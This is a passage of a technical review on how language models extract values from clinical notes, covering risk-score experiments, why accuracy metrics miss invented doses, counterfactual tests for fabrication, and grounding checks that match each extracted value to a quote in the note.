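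Ordinary code then calculated which scores were still possible. If a note supports 2 points on HEART but doesn't mention troponin, a blood test for heart damage worth 0 to 2 points, the total could be anything from 2 to 4. That range includes both low risk (0 to 3) and moderate risk (4 to 6), so the program requests the troponin result from a clinician. If the note supports 0 points, the total can't exceed 2, so the patient is at low risk whatever the troponin result and the program doesn't need to request it.

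A simulated clinician first answered every question correctly. A less reliable version couldn't answer 10% of the questions and got 5% wrong. Vera Zúñiga compared this method with three others, including an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 that read the note and decided what to ask.

| Handling of missing inputs | Accuracy, perfect clinician | Risk category too low | Questions per case | Accuracy, unreliable clinician | Risk category too low |
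|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all of them | 99.4% | 0.1% | 1.78 | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Ask only if the answer could change the category | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.92 | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Let the agent decide | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 83.5% | 0.5% |
| Treat them as normal | 91.2% | 8.5% | 0.21 | 88.0% | 8.4% |

Treating missing inputs as normal put 8.5% of patients into a risk category that was too low. In total, 8.8% of the answers were wrong, so nearly all of the errors understated patients' risk. This is expected, because a normal value adds no points to most of these scores.

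With the unreliable clinician, treating missing inputs as normal had the highest accuracy in the table. The study counted a refusal to answer as an error, and a program that fills in missing inputs seldom has to refuse. This method still classified 8.4% of patients too low, while the other methods left some patients unclassified.

Treating missing inputs as normal caused more errors when more inputs were missing. In a further test, Vera Zúñiga assumed perfect extraction and no longer forced half of the cases to be unsettled. With 10% of the inputs missing, this approach gave the right category in 96.4% of cases, compared with 89.9% at 30% missing and 82.4% at 50%. Asking the useful questions kept accuracy above 99% throughout.

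The 99.4% figure depends on having somebody to ask. A researcher working through old notes has no clinician who remembers the patient, and would have to leave many cases unsettled. Vera Zúñiga ran the extraction on 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark for medical calculations, and only 52% contained enough information to settle the category. The share was 90% for PERC, probably because a single positive finding settles it, but 13% for HEART.

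When the program treated missing inputs as normal, it gave the right category for 69% of the case reports. This figure is harder to interpret because MedCalc-Bench also treats anything a report doesn't mention as absent or normal. If the program's inputs had matched the annotators' readings of the reports, it should have matched nearly every answer, so many of the mismatches must come from different readings. For HEART, where only 22% of the categories matched, Haiku and the annotators agreed on just 73% of the inputs.

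Filling gaps with typical values can also produce correct answers that the source text doesn't support. The reports had enough information to determine the Wells category in only 19% of cases, but treating the missing inputs as normal gave the benchmark's answer in 81%. This is probably because most of the patients were in the category that normal values lead to.

The main experiment has limits too. The patients were artificial, and a model from the same family as the extractor wrote the notes, which may have made them easier for Haiku to read. Only one physician, Vera Zúñiga, reviewed the assumptions about how common each finding is. The program also removed inputs at random, whereas real doctors may be more likely to omit a normal finding than an alarming one. If so, assuming that an unmentioned finding is normal would be right more often than in this experiment. The 8.5% is therefore better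 evidence of the direction of the error than of its size in a real hospital.

A normal value is one a healthy person would have, while a typical value is the one that appears most often in a database. They may coincide, as they seem to for breathing rates on general wards. In intensive care, however, the most common value of a test may well be abnormal, so filling gaps with it could make patients look sicker than they are. A drug dose has no normal value. Vera Zúñiga didn't test typical-value lists.

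Body weight doesn't either, but filling it in with a common one can still put a patient in the wrong category. The Cockcroft-Gault formula for women is:

creatinine clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

An 80-year-old woman who weighs 45 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL has a creatinine clearance of about 27 mL a minute, which is in the study's lowest category, below 30. If the note omits her weight and a model fills in 75 kg, the average in Vera Zúñiga's artificial population, the result is about 44, which puts her in a higher category. A doctor who relied on that result could prescribe a dose that her kidneys can't clear.

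## Why accuracy scores miss invented values, and tests that expose them

Whether an evaluation detects invented doses depends on which fields it counts. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 potassium chloride mentions have a dose in the note. Suppose one model copies all 600 doses correctly and enters 20 mEq for the other 400, while another copies the same 600 and leaves the other 400 blank.

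### Scoring the thousand doses

| Score | Model that fills the gaps | Model that leaves them blank |
|---|---|---|
| Stated doses extracted correctly | 600 of 600 (100%) | 600 of 600 (100%) |
| Entered doses that the note supports | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 600 (100%) |
| Silent fields filled | 400 of 400 (100%) | 0 of 400 (0%) |
| Doses that match the hospital's tables | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

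Recall, in the top row, is the same for both models because its answer key contains only the doses that the notes give. Precision, in the next row, does reveal a problem, but it counts invented doses and misread ones as the same kind of error, and it rises whenever the dataset gains easy fields. If every mention came with nine other fields, such as the drug's name and the date, and the model got all of those right, precision would rise to 9,600 of 10,000, or 96%, even with the same 400 invented doses.

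The third row is the fabrication rate on silent fields:

fabrication rate = silent fields that the model filled / all silent fields

Easy fields don't affect this rate, but somebody has to establish which fields the notes leave out.

Published studies often divide the number of invented values by something other than the number of fields missing from the source. In *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*, a model extracted 38 attributes of each sensor from research papers, and the researchers counted a hallucination whenever it gave a value that the paper didn't report. They divided by all 38 attributes so that they could compare sensors, and got a median of 2.63%, or one attribute per sensor. If a paper had left out ten of the 38, that one invented value would be 10% of the missing attributes. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies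 for data extraction* reports fabrications as a share of all errors, which was 2.7% for ChatGPT-4o and 14.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on background data. That share can fall simply because a model makes more errors of other kinds.

The last row of the table is the most misleading. In this row, all 600 stated doses are assumed to agree with the prescription tables. Half of the other 400 patients, whose notes gave no dose, received 20 mEq, so 200 of the invented doses match the prescription tables and 200 conflict with them. A hospital checking its notes against its prescription tables would get 200 false confirmations and 200 false alarms. A team that used those tables as an answer key would choose the model that invents doses.

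A correct answer is weak evidence that a model got it from the right source. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical licensing questions and found that correct answers often scored lower than incorrect ones on causal faithfulness, a measure of whether the clinical details a model cites influence its answer. Exam questions differ from extraction because a model can answer many of them from general knowledge, but a model extracting data might also use general knowledge to fill in a dose such as 20 mEq that happens to be correct.

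### Why plausibility checks don't help

Hospitals and researchers often screen data for implausible values. A rule might reject any potassium chloride dose outside 5 to 80 mEq, or flag any dose more than two standard deviations from the average. Such rules are good at catching errors like 200 mEq entered instead of 20. But they are designed to accept common values, so they pass everything on a list of typical values.

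In the example, the true doses average 24 mEq with a standard deviation of 11.1. An invented 20 is 0.4 standard deviations from the average, closer than a real dose of 10 or 40. Filling the gaps also makes real doses look more unusual. The average drops to 22.4 and the standard deviation to 8.8, so a real dose of 40 mEq moves from 1.4 to 2.0 standard deviations above the average, at the edge of what the rule would flag.

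Comparing whole distributions is more useful. If 70% of the extracted doses are 20 mEq but only 50% of the doses in the prescription tables are, the difference is worth investigating. The comparison isn't conclusive, since nurses may omit the dose mainly when it is routine. It would also miss invented doses if the model generated each one in proportion to how common it is.

### How Kwon and colleagues scored EHR-INSPECTOR

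Kwon and colleagues scored EHR-INSPECTOR on its "consistent" and "inconsistent" labels. An entity that the system made up would lower precision, but an invented dose attached to a real entity would not directly lower it.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the system's results with the annotators'. Under both the strict and the lenient rules, it was instructed to accept a result if the label matched, even if the reason differed. This suits the task because people can reach the same label from different evidence. For "No rash", one person might cite a table entry for rash and another an entry describing the skin as intact. But the rule also accepts a correct label that the system reached by inventing a dose.

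Suppose a note says "Potassium chloride given IV, 4 March" and the system has wrongly extracted a dose of 10 mEq:

| Tables | Annotators' label | System's label and reason | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mEq, 4 March | Consistent | Consistent, because both doses are 10 | Correct |
| 20 mEq, 4 March | Consistent | Inconsistent, because 10 and 20 differ | Incorrect |
| 20 mEq, 9 March | Inconsistent, because the dates differ | Inconsistent, because 10 and 20 differ | Correct |

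The system loses a point for the invented dose only when the dates agree and the doses don't. The case with the wrong date is plausible, since problems with time made up 50.3% of the column-level inconsistencies in the dataset. Under the lenient rules, even the incorrect result might pass, because "10 and 20 differ" sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't look at the note.

Kwon and colleagues validated the judge carefully. They reviewed 300 of its strict decisions themselves and agreed with 99.46%. Four clinical practitioners reviewed 200 lenient decisions and agreed with 95.35% on average. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 as the judge gave similar scores. This is good evidence that the judge applied the rules as a person would. But the reviewers were applying the same rules, which don't require checking whether an extracted value is in the note.

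The practitioners' instructions on hallucination told them to reject a result if the system made up table records to claim consistency. Making up a dose that isn't in the note is a different error. The materials listed for them were the system's prediction, the annotators' answer and the judge's reasoning. The note wasn't listed separately, so they may have had no easy way to notice an invented dose.

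The error analysis has a similar gap, because its five categories describe what goes wrong during verification and none covers values invented during extraction. Kwon and colleagues also sampled only errors, which excluded any entity with an invented dose and a correct label.

Even error counts within a category can mislead. GPT-OSS 20B made relatively few mistakes about time and tools, but Kwon and colleagues say this is mainly because it often stopped before reaching the steps where such mistakes happen.

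### What other extraction studies count

To measure fabrication, an answer key must be able to record that a document gives no value. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, build this into their scoring. Their benchmark has 35 PDF documents and 12,867 fields. It distinguishes a field with a value, a field explicitly marked as empty (null), and a field that is missing from the output. Applied to potassium doses, the scheme would work like this:

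| Answer key | Model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mEq | No dose field | Omission |
| 15 mEq | 10 mEq | Accuracy error |
| Null | 10 mEq | Hallucination |
| Null | Null | Correct |

In the benchmark by Ferguson and colleagues, an anchored value would count as an accuracy error and a fabricated value as a hallucination. They separate omission from hallucination because omission loses true information, while hallucination adds false information. They also score form and content separately. In one domain, 90% of the outputs were valid JSON, but the pass rate for their content was only 12.5%. The documents are company filings, credit agreements, research papers, résumés and sports results, so the benchmark provides a method for testing extraction from clinical notes but no results for them.

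Somil and colleagues apply the same principle to prescriptions, and their results show that a correctness score can be a poor predictor of how often a model fills in blank fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on correctness than Muse Spark 1.2 (67.0% against 64.5%) but filled about twice as many blank fields. GPT-5.6 filled the fewest, but it had the most errors in the benchmark's most serious category, which covers invented drugs and wrong active ingredients.

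Clinical studies sometimes collect the counts needed to calculate a fabrication rate but don't calculate it. In the radiation-oncology study *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracted up to 61 details about each of 100 prostate cancer patients from German notes. The prompt gave it a default answer for anything it couldn't find. For ten test patients, the output matched the reference data 83.8% of the time. In 4.8% of cases the model and the reference both had the default, and in 3.0% the model gave a specific value where the reference had the default.

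The 3.0% rate is low partly because most of the fields had a specific value in the reference, so the model had no chance to invent one. Where the reference had the default, the model supplied a value in 38% of cases (3.0 / (3.0 + 4.8)), though this figure is very imprecise because it comes from only ten patients. The team attributes the added values mainly to confusion between clinical and pathological cancer stage, which would make most of them real facts in the wrong field rather than typical values.

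A note can contain a value that the reference data lacks. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* measures hallucination by how often the model MedGemma 3 gave a value where the reference data had none. That is a sensible start, but it assumes that the people who compiled the reference missed nothing. The radiation-oncology team reread the notes for 24 patients whose reference data lacked the date of an ECOG score, which rates how well a patient copes with daily life. For 23 of them, the note did contain the information. The model's date was right for 14, so relying on the reference would have meant counting 14 correct extractions as fabrications.

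In *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026) used four small models to extract test results from 532 breast cancer pathology reports. For each biomarker, the possible answers were "positive", "negative", "equivocal" and "not reported". They say measuring hallucination directly was beyond the study's scope and offer precision as indirect evidence. But precision also falls when a model mistakes a negative result for a positive one. A more direct measure would be how often the model gave a result when the report contained none, which a table comparing the true and extracted categories would show.

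High accuracy can hide poor results in a rare category. With one type of prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy for HER2, a protein that helps determine treatment, had a confidence interval of 93.8% to 97.3%, but its F1 was only 56.6%. F1 was probably an average over the categories, so poor results in a rare one counted as much as good results in a common one.

The software that Jain and colleagues used also entered "not reported" when a model's output lacked a field. This is cautious when the report contains the result, because the omission counts as an error. But if the report doesn't contain the result, the omission counts as a correct answer, so a model that often omitted fields would appear to be good at recognizing missing results.

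Some scoring schemes don't distinguish "no" from "not documented". When Murin merged the two into one answer, most of the disagreement between the three prompts disappeared. Scoring "yes" against everything else would hide cases where a prompt led the model to answer "no" about something not documented in the note.

### Tests that change one thing at a time

A fabrication rate shows how often a model invents values but not why. To find the cause, a researcher can change one part of the input, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs.

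| Test | What to change | What to count | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove a stated dose from the note | Edited notes that still yield a dose | Fabrication from all causes combined |
| List removal | Keep the item names but remove their typical values | Change in the fabrication rate | The list's effect |
| List replacement | Reorder the typical values or swap in others | Invented doses that follow the new list | Copying from the list, as opposed to training |
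| Marker | Add a distinctive value to the list | Outputs that contain it | Copying from the list |
| Instruction removal | Delete the sentence about attaching values | Change in the fabrication rate | The instruction's effect |
| Rare values | Change a common dose in the note to a rare one | Rare doses copied exactly | Anchoring |

Researchers can test for invented doses by deleting the dose from any note that contains one. For example, they might delete "40 mEq" from "Potassium chloride 40 mEq IV", along with any other mention of the dose, which might appear in a medication list or as "two 20 mEq bags". The model then processes both versions. It should return 40 for the original and a blank for the edited note. If it returns 20 for the edited note, it has invented a dose. If it returns 40, the researchers probably missed another mention.

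A model that overlooks potassium chloride entirely will produce no dose for the edited note, but this doesn't show that it avoids inventing values. The test should therefore run both versions and count only notes where the model found the dose in the original and still found the drug after the edit.

The edited sentence should also read naturally. A tag such as "REDACTED" would show that something is missing, which could make the model either more careful or more inclined to guess. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which used such tags in medical exam questions, cites earlier work suggesting that they make little difference but recommends checking with neutral placeholders. For doses, it is simpler to delete the words and close the gap, since nurses often write sentences without a dose anyway. Notes that never had a dose may still differ from edited notes in other ways, so it's worth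 including some after a person has confirmed that they contain no dose.

**The list and the instruction.** These may reinforce each other, so a researcher should test all four combinations on the same silent notes. The fabrication rates below are invented:

| | Instruction kept | Instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical values kept | 30% | 10% |
| Typical values removed | 12% | 4% |

Removing the list of typical values lowers the rate by 18 percentage points if the instruction stays, but by only 6 if the instruction has already been removed. A researcher who tested the list only after deleting the instruction would greatly underestimate the list's effect in the published prompt. The remaining 4% must come from something else, such as the worked example, the output format or training. Researchers can test the first two the same way, by changing the number in the worked example or whether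 the format allows a blank.

Replacing the list of typical values in the prompt can help show where an invented value came from. Suppose the list contains 20, 40 and 10, and the model invents a dose of 20. It may have copied the list, but 20 mEq is also common in its training data. If the list is replaced with 12, 18 and 35 and the invented doses change to match, the model is copying. If they stay at 20, training is the more likely source. Reordering the original values tests whether the model favours whichever comes first.

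A distinctive number, or marker, makes copying easier to recognise. A researcher could include 13.7 among the typical doses of potassium chloride listed in the prompt, after making sure that it appears nowhere else in the prompt, the note or the patient's tables. If the model then gives 13.7 as a dose, the number almost certainly came from the list. Using a different marker for each drug would show which entry the model had copied.

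The marker has to be believable, because a model that copies 20 might not copy 9,999. It should also be harmless, and 13.7 mEq is smaller than many ordinary doses. Even so, the test should use only copies of records that no clinician will use. If the marker never appears, the list may still be the source of invented values, since the model may copy only the familiar numbers on it, so the marker test works best alongside list replacement.

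The radiation-oncology study used 1 January 1901 as its default for missing dates. Nobody would mistake that for the date of a recent cancer diagnosis, and a simple search finds every instance.

**Rare values.** This test checks whether a model changes values that are written in a note, whereas the other tests mostly concern notes that omit them. A researcher takes notes with a dose of 20 mEq and makes two edited versions of each, one with a common dose, 40, and one with a rare dose, 15. The version with 40 is a control for the effect of editing. If the model copied 40 correctly in 298 of 300 notes and 15 in only 280, it would seem to copy rare doses less reliably. If the difference disappeared when the researcher removed the typical-value list from the prompt, the list would be the likely cause.

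If a model changes a dose of 15 to 10 or 20, that suggests anchoring, while a change to 150 looks more like a misreading. Capable models will probably copy nearly all clearly typed doses, so the test should include some garbled doses whose correct readings are decided in advance.

### Which of these tests have been tried

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* seems to be the most closely related clinical study. It redacted exam questions and also planted misleading hints in them. Models tended to follow the hints, and acknowledging a hint didn't make them less likely to follow it. A list of typical values could act as a similar hint. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the study the closest partial solution to checking whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer. It also cautions that a change in output after an edit doesn't by itself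 prove that the original explanation was faithful. The exam questions were multiple choice, so the results can't show how often a model would fill in a blank dose.

Two other studies remove information from a model's input:

- *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* had models write dermatology notes without any information about the skin lesion. Image-search systems trained on these notes did much worse. On one dataset, the score fell from 0.77 to between 0.34 and 0.60.
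- *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) removed important evidence from money-laundering cases to see whether a model updated its explanation. The score was 0.57 for a system that only retrieved evidence and 0.76 for one that also tested its conclusions against altered facts.

Murin's study shows that same-note comparisons are practical on a large scale and don't need human labels. On 1,500 discharge summaries, switching to a larger model changed the extracted main reason for admission for almost half the notes, while rewording the prompt changed it for roughly one in eight.

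No published study appears to have removed, replaced or planted values in a typical-value list for clinical extraction, or deleted only the instruction to attach them. These tests are proposals, as are the deletion and rare-value tests for doses in clinical notes. There is no obvious technical obstacle to running them, since researchers have run similar experiments outside medicine, such as the copying experiments that deleted the closest example from a prompt.

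### How many notes to test

A model that leaves the dose blank in every test may still fabricate one occasionally. If the true fabrication rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that fabricates values in 1% of tests has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 tests without a failure, and a model with a higher rate has a smaller chance. If a model passes all 300, the 95% upper bound on its fabrication rate is therefore about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this bound.

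| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three failures to about 2.6%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the use. In a dataset with 400,000 dose fields for which the notes give no dose, a 1% rate would mean 4,000 invented doses.

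The tests must be independent. Three hundred blanks from ten long notes provide less evidence than 300 blanks from 300 notes, because a nurse's style or a note's layout may affect every dose in that note. Running one note 300 times provides even less. To account for this, Jain and colleagues treated each pathology report as a unit when they calculated confidence intervals. The bound also applies only to notes and drugs like those in the test, so a sample of only potassium chloride would provide little evidence about insulin.

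To compare two prompts, a researcher can count the notes whose results differ. Suppose the researcher runs 300 notes that state no dose, with and without the typical-value list. If 24 yield a dose only with the list and 6 only without it, the list probably has an effect, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 700 experiments. The researcher should also run the unchanged prompt twice, because a model can give different answers to the same input. If 30 notes change between those identical runs, 15 in each direction, then 30 changes after an edit would be unremarkable unless most went the same way.

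## Checking each value against the note

A grounding check can show whether the 20 mEq in one patient's row came from that patient's note, because it tests whether a specific passage of the note supports the value. A fabrication rate can't show this for an individual value, because it describes how a model behaves with a prompt. A program can run the grounding check on every value before passing the data on.

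### The check step by step

1. Have the model return an exact quote from the note with every value, along with the quote's location.
2. Search the note for the quote at that location.
3. Check that the quote contains the value, after converting units if necessary.
4. Check that the value belongs to the entity. In "KCl given, furosemide 40 mg given", the 40 is the dose of furosemide (a drug that makes patients pass more urine), not of potassium chloride.
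5. Check for negation and time. "KCl 10 mEq held" means that the patient didn't get the drug, and "KCl 10 mEq if K below 3.5" is a plan.
6. If the value fails any step, record "not documented" and log the value, the quote and the step it failed.

It's better not to ask a model for the character position of a value in the note, because language models count characters badly. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, had models find medical terms in discharge summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 found 3% of the annotated terms when it had to give their positions, and 55% when it gave the words and an occurrence number, such as the third "hypertension", and a program worked out the position. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 9% and 45%.

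Another option is to have the model return only line numbers and have a program copy the text, so the model cannot reword it. *SafeLLM* (2026) tested this on clinical guidelines and found that it worked best for documents laid out like protocols. The model can still pick the wrong line, so the later steps are still needed.

A program can do steps 2 and 3 by itself. Steps 4 and 5 are much harder because they require checking what the sentence means.

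Step 6 also needs care because a failed check shows that the note doesn't support this value, but the note may still give another one. If a nurse wrote 15 mEq and the model returned 10, the 10 fails, but "not documented" would also be wrong. The program should therefore have the note searched once more for a dose before recording the field as not documented. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that looks for warning signs of bowel cancer in notes. The system sometimes correctly rejected a bad quote, then answered "no" without looking for a better one.

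### A ten that isn't a dose

Suppose the whole note is "KCl repleted. Last seen 10 days ago." and the model has extracted a potassium chloride dose of 10. ("Repleted" means that staff gave the drug to restore a low level.) A program that searches the note for "10" would accept this dose, even though the 10 refers to days, and so would a program that searches for both "KCl" and "10" anywhere in the note.

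The six steps reject the dose whichever quote the model offers:

| Quote | Fails at | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "KCl 10 mEq repleted" | Step 2 | These words aren't in the note |
| "KCl repleted" | Step 3 | The quote doesn't contain 10 |
| "Last seen 10 days ago" | Step 4 | The 10 counts days |
| The whole note | Step 4 | The quote contains the drug and the number, but the 10 still counts days |

The second search finds no dose either, so the program records "not documented" and logs the 10.

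A simple rule for step 4 could require the number to be in the same sentence as the drug and be followed by a dose unit. That works here, but it would reject the correct 40 in "KCl given. 40 mEq over four hours." It would also accept 40 as the potassium chloride dose in "KCl and furosemide 40 mg given", at least if the extracted value had no unit, as in the published prompt's potassium chloride example.

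Models do make these errors. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), experts audited clinical indices that a 14-billion-parameter model had extracted from notes and found 11 errors. In three, the note contained the index's name but no value, and the model supplied one. In others, the model assigned a real value to the wrong visit, which the time check in step 5 is meant to catch.

### Correct values that a strict check rejects

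Checks can also be too literal. A program that accepts only entries that match the note character for character would reject all five entries below, but only the last one is wrong.

| Note | Extracted entry | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "KCl 1.5 g IV" | 20 mEq | Stated value, unit converted |
| "Discharged on Glucophage" | Metformin | Stated, under the drug's generic name |
| "Two 20 mEq bags of KCl given" | 40 mEq in total | Inferred value |
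| "Hip surgery 3 March", "postoperative day 3" | 6 March | Inferred value |
| "KCl repleted" | 20 mEq | Not documented |

A program can check the conversion in the first row. One milliequivalent of potassium chloride weighs about 0.0746 g, so 1.5 g is 20.1 mEq. Since 1.5 is rounded, the true weight could be from 1.45 to 1.55 g, or 19.4 to 20.8 mEq. An entry of 20 falls within that range, but 10 doesn't.

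Inferred values need their own label. If the program counted them as stated, readers would look for a "6 March" that isn't in the note, and if it deleted them, the dataset would lose good information. Each inferred entry should include a quote for every fact it depends on and the rule that connects them, here the date of surgery plus three days. This requirement also excludes typical doses. A model could call 20 mEq an inference from "KCl repleted", but it would have no second fact about the patient to quote and no rule for choosing 20 rather than 40.

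*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the vendor Augnito, shows how many false alarms a literal check can cause. A language model wrote clinical notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations, and a model acting as judge looked for invented claims. When the judge had to flag everything the conversation didn't explicitly contain, it flagged 35.2% of claims on average, while human annotators flagged 10.4%. A revised judge that accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences flagged 9.1%.

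The revised judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims despite the similar averages. The revised judge also had access to medical reference data and searched all parts of the conversation's facts, so its more lenient treatment of inference doesn't explain the whole drop. But it still had to reject any drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the conversation, so it should have flagged a typical dose of potassium chloride.

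*AgenticSum* (2026) uses the opposite definition for clinical summaries and counts a statement as unsupported if it requires any inference or medical knowledge. Extraction can use both definitions, because the strict one suits values labeled "stated" and a looser one suits values labeled "inferred".

### How CheckEHR did it in 2024

CheckEHR had a model copy each entity's details into small tables, and its self-correction step was an early check that those tables were grounded in the note. The prompt for creating the tables told the model not to infer anything the note didn't state, even common knowledge.

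The model added units such as "mmHg" anyway, and it also invented other details. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, it recorded the time of a measurement as "admission" because the measurement appeared under the heading "Physical examination". The invented time could be more harmful than the unit because a later step uses the time to decide which table rows to search.

The self-correction step turns every copied detail into a separate question, such as whether the note directly mentions that the patient's haemoglobin is 13.3. The model must give a quote and answer yes or no, and the system keeps only the details that get a yes. Each question names both the entity and the value, so it covers steps 3 and 4 of the grounding check. However, the paper doesn't describe a program that checks whether the quote is in the note.

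In the prompt's example, the correct answer for the haemoglobin unit, g/dL, is no, because the note gives only the number. That's right if the question is what the note states. But the unit is a safe inference, because the same result in grams per litre would be 133. A system with an "inferred" label could have kept it. (The "Weight 90" of a very small adult is different, because 90 is a possible number in both pounds and kilograms.)

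Kwon and colleagues also replaced the output of successive steps with correct answers to see where the system lost accuracy. They did this on a quarter of the test set, and with GPT-3.5 the results were:

| Steps with correct answers supplied | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.45% | 50.75% |
| Finding entities | 76.11% | 77.70% |
| The above, plus classifying times and choosing tables | 82.49% | 78.99% |
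| The above, plus creating the small table, self-correction and reformatting | 92.83% | 94.93% |

The last replacement raised recall by about 10 percentage points and precision by about 16, so turning prose into table entries caused a lot of errors even with self-correction in place. These gains don't show how many of the errors were invented details, because misread values, missed details and badly formatted dates would also have lowered the scores. Kwon and colleagues didn't report a run without self-correction, so the results don't show how much it helped. Self-correction can only remove details, so it couldn't have recovered ones the model had missed.

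### Matching text with a program

Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. It catches made-up quotes and numbers that aren't in the quote. Vera Zúñiga used this rule in the risk-score study, where an input without a matching quote became "unknown".

Checking that a quote appears in the note does not catch real quotes that support something else, and results from VERGE suggest that this problem is common. In VERGE, Llama 3.1 8B decides whether a note documents each of six symptoms or a family history of bowel cancer, and it gives a quote for each yes. A program compares the quote with the note, and the model then judges whether the passage supports that finding in that patient at that time.

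The checks flagged 367 of 4,033 answers. Eight of those had a quote with no basis in the note, while 222 failed the second check. In one of the 222, the model answered that a patient had abdominal pain but correctly quoted a sentence about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. An exact-match check would have accepted this answer because the quote was in the note.

These are counts of what the system flagged, and 226 of the 367 answers stayed the same after review, so many flags may have been false alarms. Typical doses might also produce a different mix. If the note contains no dose, a model that has to quote one may be more likely to make up the quote, which exact matching would catch.

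Approximate matching needs more caution with doses than with symptoms. VERGE accepts quotes that closely resemble the note's wording, which is reasonable when a model has changed a word or two. But "KCl 10 mEq IV" and "KCl 40 mEq IV" differ only in the dose. Numbers should match exactly and in full, so that 10 doesn't match part of 100. VERGE also disregards quotes with five or fewer characters, not counting spaces. This would sensibly exclude "10 mEq", which doesn't name the drug.

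Programs can also apply more elaborate rules. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker that uses no language model. It breaks a summary and the patient's record into short statements and compares their numbers, negations and times. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, its precision was 89% and its recall 82%, but these scores cover statements of every kind and may differ for drug doses. A person can trace each result back to a rule, which helps when somebody disputes the result.

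### Entailment models

An entailment model judges whether one text supports another. It should accept that "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan" supports the claim that there is a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the left side, although the wording is different. To check a dose, a program would turn the extracted row into a sentence, such as "The patient received 10 mEq of potassium chloride", and use the model to check whether the note supports it. The model should reject that sentence if the note is "KCl repleted. Last seen 10 days ago.", which gives no dose.

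The example comes from *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024), which tested this kind of judgement on notes from three hospital systems. Small models trained specifically for entailment, such as RoBERTa, did consistently worse than large general ones, so the study used GPT-4o. Clinical experts labelled 1,036 pairs of texts for comparison. GPT-4o recognised 96% of the pairs in which the experts found support, but the experts rejected about one in seven of the pairs it accepted (86% precision).

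In a grounding check, wrongly accepting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets an invented value through with apparent proof. The 86% figure doesn't directly predict accuracy on extracted doses. About half of the pairs in the full dataset tested whether a list of facts covered a sentence of the note, rather than whether the note supported a fact. The experts also disagreed fairly often, with a kappa of 0.67. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

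Zeba and colleagues cite an even weaker result for a small entailment model, which classified only half of a set of public health claims correctly. Small models still appeal to hospitals that can't send notes to an outside company, but a hospital should test one on its own notes before relying on it.

### A second language model

A general language model can do the same job with a prompt, and it can also use the context and generate an explanation for its label. The most thorough clinical test is in *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). The system splits a summary of a hospital stay into statements and retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's other notes. Llama 3.1 70B then labels each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". One summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but the notes showed that staff had intubated the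 patient for a procedure, so the model labeled the statement "not supported".

Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements from 100 MIMIC-III patients. The final label was the majority's, with further review where the clinicians disagreed. For summaries written by a model, VeriFact matched the final label on 92.7% of full sentences and 88.8% of shorter single claims. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims.

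This comparison somewhat overstates VeriFact's accuracy, because an individual usually agrees more with a consensus than with another individual. The records also supported most of the statements in these summaries, so a checker could score well without being especially good at catching unsupported ones. For summaries written by doctors, which included information from outside the available notes, agreement was only about 79% even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels. VeriFact tended to choose "not supported" where the clinicians chose "not addressed". An extraction program has to distinguish the two, because it should correct a dose that contradicts the note but leave the field blank if the note doesn't mention a dose.

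*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used several models as a jury and took the majority verdict. The jury's agreement with a panel of seven physicians had a kappa of 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert. But the jury only checked whether important facts appeared in a summary. That measures omissions, so the result is weak evidence that a jury would notice an added dose.

Models can also approve obvious errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers deliberately introduced errors into a table of data from published documents and asked a model to review it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells affected by swapped rows or columns, where each entry was genuine but belonged to something else. It also accepted three of four passages of unrelated text, and cited a page as the source for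 two of them. Looking up the cited pages with a program would have caught those two, so a program should verify the quote even when a model makes the final judgement.

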